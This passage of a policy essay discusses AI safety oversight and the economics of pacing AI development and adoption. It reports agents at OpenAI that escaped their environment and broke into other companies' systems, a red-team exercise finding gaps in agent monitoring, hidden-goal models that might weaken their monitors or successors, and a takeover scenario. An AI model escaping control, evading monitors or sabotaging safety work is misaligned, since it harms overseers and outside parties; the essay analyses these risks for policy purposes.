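The useful period appears to have begun. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, and both Anthropic and METR consider the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models low, which is roughly what the plan needs. But the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July suggest that a model can be unsafe to leave unsupervised long before it could cause a catastrophe.

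The AI doing the safety research could also undermine it. A model with a hidden goal might overlook the same goal in its successor, or weaken the software that monitors it. People will probably be most tempted to rely on such a model when it behaves well almost all the time, because they will have stopped expecting trouble.

Companies do monitor their agents. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These figures show how much the company relies on AI to monitor AI, but they don't include harmful actions that both systems missed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal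 agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live system, but METR has not verified this.

### Does the path matter?

Some people think that neither slow integration nor a useful period for safety research would change the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they answer the question *What if AI is developed only slowly* by saying that this "would very likely be catastrophic".

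The supplement describes its prediction as one about "endpoints, not pathways", and it doesn't forecast how long the dangerous stage will take to arrive. It could take six months, or the field could stall for six years and then need another six to develop a new insight. In either case, the supplement predicts that AI will improve faster than people can improve themselves, so AI systems will gain more and more power. Eventually some group of them could take the planet's resources for itself. After that, the future goes well only if part of that group cares deeply about people being happy, healthy and free.

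The usual reply is that people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI defends iterative deployment this way, and its July incident gives the argument some support. After the agents escaped, the company hardened its research environments, extended its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It learned these lessons from internal use, before the public had the models.

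The two sides disagree about whether such lessons affect the last condition in the supplement's argument, which is that AI systems capable of taking over care about people. If twelve years of research made such care more likely, the path would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares think experience with weaker systems won't carry over reliably, because people could safely correct those systems but can't correct one able to take over. OpenAI's fixes don't settle the disagreement, because they concern agents that people caught.

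The supplement seems right about integration, at least for this danger. A company can build a model's successor whether or not hospitals have adapted to the current one, so slow integration does little to delay the point of no return. The supplement is less convincing about slow development. A twelve-year delay gives people time to find better methods or agree to stop, and the short answer gives no reason why they must fail at both.

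### A brake that still has to be built

The remedies aimed at this problem try to slow development itself. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

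The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made the statement easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that "at some point in the future" the world would need to pace AI development. Preparing early makes sense because governments can't check that rival companies have slowed down unless they already have some way to see what those companies are doing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that it will be too late if nobody prepares in advance. But the statement gains no time until somebody builds a way to slow development and decides to use it. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

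Amodei's essay of June 2026 focused on blocking unsafe releases, which does nothing about a model the company uses only internally. To cover internal use, the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

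Outsiders see only released models, and evaluators inside the companies would help with this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. During METR's visit, though, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public and drop a planned check, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if a law guaranteed their access and let them report everything to a government agency, including what the public couldn't read.

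### What could people learn in 60 to 90 days?

A wait of 60 to 90 days would give internal use an adoption lag of two to three months, where it now has almost none. Some earlier cases show what people have managed in comparable periods:

| What people did | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released, noticed and undid the flattering GPT-4o update | 5 days |
| METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 3 weeks |
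| US agencies detected a rare clotting disorder after a vaccine's authorisation | 45 days |
| METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI improved newer models enough to retire GPT-4o | More than 5 months |
| Merck withdrew Vioxx after the FDA received the first worrying trial | 51 months |

Evaluators could therefore look for abrupt faults, try to break the model's safeguards and test the systems that monitor it, though they would have little time even for this. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and it produced an estimate that METR called highly uncertain. Evaluators would also need to know beforehand what to test, since designing a new test and agreeing on what the results mean could take the whole wait.

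They would learn much less about faults that take time to appear. If people at Anthropic kept reviewing 50 transcripts a week, they would read about 640 in 90 days. A model that misbehaved only when it had unusual authority, or only when it believed nobody was checking, could easily pass. The wait is also meant to prevent a model from building a flawed successor, but reviewers can't observe that fault directly during the wait, because the company starts building the successor with the model's help only afterward.

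The wait might do more good simply by slowing development. If a company normally takes T months to go from one much stronger model to the next, and the wait adds W months to each round, the company moves at T/(T + W) of its former pace. A three-month wait would reduce a company on a twelve-month cycle to 80% of its former pace. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would reduce it to 25%. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when it is fastest, which is also when people most need the time. These figures show the largest possible slowdown, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

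The rule would need to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. A limit on the total improvement since the last full evaluation would close this loophole, if evaluators could measure that improvement. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum, so the tests may be least reliable for the strongest models.

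Companies would also find other uses for their computers. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI did not say how much of the shifted work was safety research. In the preceding weeks, while OpenAI was restoring its research systems after the agents' escape, most of the Astra-class computing had gone to testing safety and security improvements. A law that imposed a wait could similarly require companies to reserve part of the idle computing power for evaluators and safety teams until the wait was over.

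## Whether slower adoption is safer: learning by use and learning by waiting

A compulsory wait makes people safer only if they learn or build something while it lasts. Economists disagree about how fast people should adopt a risky technology, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover its harms and whether people can give it up afterwards.

### A two-period example

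Suppose a technology is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. At full scale, it is worth +1 per period if good and −5 if bad. There are two equally weighted periods. Full adoption is then worth 0.4 per period on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5).

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once, with no way back | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth just by waiting | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
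| Run a 10% pilot that reveals the truth, with no way back | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adopt fully at once, learn the truth by using it, and be able to stop | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pilot does slightly worse than waiting because, if the technology is bad, the 10% who tried it are stuck with it.

The best policy therefore depends on whether adoption can be reversed and how people learn. They should wait if adoption is irreversible and they learn simply by waiting, but adopt at once if they can stop later and learn only by using the technology. A pause in which nobody learns anything is the worst policy in the table.

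Waiting is worth only 0.1 more than irreversible full adoption, and a small change in the odds reverses that order. If the chance that the technology is bad were 9% rather than 10%, adopting at once would be worth 0.92 and waiting 0.91. A society that could learn from use and then stop would gain 0.4 more by adopting at once than by waiting, so it could spend up to 0.4 on keeping adoption reversible and still do at least as well as by waiting. For a hospital, that spending might be the salaries of nurses who can still sort patients by hand.

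If the pilot reveals the truth with probability q, and people adopt fully when it reveals nothing, the pilot is worth 0.44 + 0.45q. It is better than immediate full adoption only if q is above 0.8.

### If people learn by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about a new technology's risks as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, however few sectors use the technology.

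A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that time, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose by being stuck. In the paper's illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at about 1% a year, and half the sectors would be stuck. The least dangerous sectors switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

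Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the seemingly odd conclusion that a technology should spread more slowly if it improves faster. First, they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes being stuck with it more harmful. Second, faster improvement makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

This result holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds everything the new technology produces there. Even then, adoption may be faster at first because the technology becomes useful sooner. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement calls for faster but still gradual adoption. The two cases could apply to different uses of the same AI model. A faulty tool for writing adverts probably does less damage than its output is worth, while a faulty tool that controls a power grid might do far more.

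The long schedules also depend on the assumption that a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Nobody in the model can learn faster by running an experiment. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Their argument is reasonable for malware, which researchers can test in a laboratory, but less so for nurses' loss of skill. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might itself increase the risk, and leave both possibilities for later work.

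### If people learn by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so a trial with 10% of society has a 10% chance of revealing the harm.

Under this assumption, a small pilot in the example would be worth only 0.485, compared with 0.8 for irreversible full adoption. The best irreversible choice would be 90% adoption, worth 0.805.

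In Gans's model, learning by use always favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. In the example, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance that the technology is bad is below 2 in 7 (about 29%), compared with 1 in 6 (about 17%) without learning. Between those limits, people should adopt a technology they expect to do more harm than good in the first period, because they can stop if it proves bad and keep the benefits if it proves good.

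If adoption is irreversible, being able to learn should make optimists adopt less and pessimists adopt more. People who think the chance of harm is 10% would adopt the technology fully if they couldn't learn anything, but should hold back slightly if they can. People who think it is 18% would refuse the technology if they couldn't learn anything, but should adopt a little under half of it if doing so lets them find out more.

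*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, explains that the case for a pause depends on learning during it. It lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But even widespread use may not quickly reveal how serious the harms are, as with the painkiller Vioxx.

The opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing. This advice is more cautious than the formal model, in which small experiments usually find nothing. It makes sense if a small trial can be much more informative than its size suggests.

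*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for this. In its model, a test on m users produces information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose certainty requires the whole population. If α is 0.5, a test on 10% of people has a 32% chance of producing information. For that chance to reach the 80% that the pilot in the example needs, α has to be below about 0.1. An α that low is plausible for a fault that crashes every computer it reaches, but not for one that harms one patient in 5,000.

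### Developers who are more optimistic than the public

A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes may still want to move faster than society should. Suppose the developer thinks the technology in the example has a 1% chance of being bad, while everyone else thinks the chance is 10%. The developer then expects immediate adoption to be worth 1.88 and waiting to be worth 0.99. Making it liable for all the damage wouldn't change its mind, because it doesn't expect to do much.

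Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But the tax would have to be higher for optimistic developers, which would give them a reason to pretend to be worried. Limited liability makes the problem worse, since a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than its assets are worth.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. When uncertainty is high, the regulator first limits the system to a test group, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw it. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release at once. They cite Project Glasswing as an example of such a limited release, although its main purpose was to let defenders prepare.

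Their model mostly assumes that a release can be reversed. For irreversible releases, they conclude that the regulator should allow those with positive expected value and forbid the rest. However, they represent irreversibility by leaving out the second period, so there is no later decision for a test to improve. In the two-period example, an irreversible pilot that reveals the truth still beats full adoption, because 90% of people have not yet committed.

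### What an adaptive speed limit is

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The firm and the regulator may learn from greater scale, from the passage of time, or from the two together, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it is hurt less by losses or gains more from success.

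Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps the technology's scale at each date, based on what it has learned so far. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. For the triage tool, the cap might be 5% of emergency departments in the first year. If the tool's ratings matched what later happened to patients, the regulator could raise the cap to 20%. Otherwise, it could keep the cap at 5%.

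According to the first theorem, the right adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee. This limit caps the firm at the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm operates at the cap, it carries out the regulator's plan. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, so if it has a reason to stay below the cap, holding back also benefits society.

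The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change might rush ahead, or stop early, to influence the new ones.

Both theorems assume that the technology is either good or bad, that more of a good technology is always better and more of a bad one always worse, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competitors who might take its customers. The best worst-case guarantee also may not give the best average result.

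An adaptive speed limit can allow fast adoption. In the two-period example, the right cap would allow full adoption from the start if the chance of a bad technology were 9%. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

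### The case for fast adoption

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people miss out on benefits. In the two-period example, there is a 90% chance that waiting gives up a whole period of gains and brings no benefit. If the triage tool makes fewer mistakes than the average nurse, a hospital that delays adopting it will send some patients to the waiting room when they should have seen a doctor. The prospect of regulation can also discourage invention. Gans cites a study in which patents on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

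Fast adoption can also reveal visible faults sooner, as it did with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and it gives defenders better tools. A rule that slowed all uses of AI equally would delay both benefits.

Slowing down can prolong a danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of operating the current model, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Spreading the same progress over more months adds to the operating risk and leaves the risk of moving unchanged, unless people use the time to make AI safer. If the current triage tool is dangerous and the next version is safer, delaying the next version leads to more deaths.

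Gan also estimates what extra time could achieve if people used it well. The scenario concerns AI development rather than adoption and is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original schedule, the chance falls to 8%, even if safety research is only slightly more productive than the plan requires. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so nobody knows whether the plan would work.

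Restraint may also end abruptly, with organisations that held back adopting a much stronger AI model all at once and with little practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI. In its model, a firm that waits keeps its options open but develops no ability of its own to use AI, while a firm that runs a pilot learns about its own organisation before it commits. A speed limit that allows pilots in many organisations would therefore prepare them better than a ban that ends on a fixed date.

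However, fast adoption causes harm even when the technology works and everyone knows it. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two transitions in which AI eventually displaces the same number of workers. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 14.6 years in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. In the slower transition, at most 2.6% of the workforce is displaced in any year, while the same formula gives about 8.7% for the faster one. Retraining programmes have limited places, so faster displacement means longer queues, and more people give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slower transition to 26% in the faster one.

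In this simulation, the faster transition makes society better off only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. If governments provided more retraining capacity, that threshold could fall to 3.4%. American firms are taking up AI at a pace that would take them from 10% to 90% adoption in eight to nine years, which lies between the two transitions. But adoption can spread among firms long before AI displaces any workers. Levy Yeyati's results are therefore better evidence for expanding retraining early than for any particular speed limit on adoption.

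### What a real speed limit would cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Their model measures a technology's scale with a single number, but a real regulator would have to choose what to count.

A cap on users is the easiest limit to apply to a model that runs on its developer's servers. But an account may belong to one student or to a company that serves a million patients. If the company resells the model inside its own product, the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

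A cap on permitted actions limits harm more directly. The triage tool could at first only make recommendations, then rate simple cases by itself, and only later handle the rest. Utah takes this approach by limiting an AI prescriber to a short list of acne treatments. Such a list is harder to write for a general-purpose agent, because sending an email might be harmless or might authorise a bank transfer.

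A cap on the share of a sector that can use the same system addresses the danger that everyone relies on it. A regulator could, for example, let only a fifth of a region's emergency departments use tools built on any one model, so that ambulances could go elsewhere if that model failed. The regulator would need vendors to disclose which model they use and report when they change it, and would have to decide which hospitals go first.

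Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler limit by sector. Firms in sectors where AI could do little damage may use it freely, while firms in other sectors have to wait until a set date. This can improve on having no regulation, particularly where the firms most eager to adopt AI would do the most harm to other people. A tax at the same rate for every sector couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

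Deciding when to raise a cap is harder than counting whatever it limits. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing a pause on AI development would have to check that no computing power goes into training or improving models, while one enforcing a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe would have to measure the risk itself. An adaptive limit on adoption similarly requires evidence of harm as well as a count of users. Developers have much of the data but also a reason to interpret it favourably, so hospitals would have to report what happened to patients, and someone independent would have to compare those reports with the developers' data.

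If each such review took twelve months and the caps were 5%, 20% and 100%, full adoption would take at least two years, however fast hospitals wanted to move. A speed limit can therefore lengthen the adoption lag to fit the response time, as long as it is in force on the day of release.

Developers can't enforce limits on the use of open-weight models. They can't, for example, release the weights to only 5% of the public and see what happens. Limits on the organisations that use AI still work, since a health regulator can inspect a hospital whichever model it runs, but they don't stop criminals, who won't ask a regulator for permission.

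A country that limits its own developers also has to consider foreign ones. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. After that, unless the rival had agreed to a similar limit, restricting domestic developers might mostly lead people to use the rival's models.
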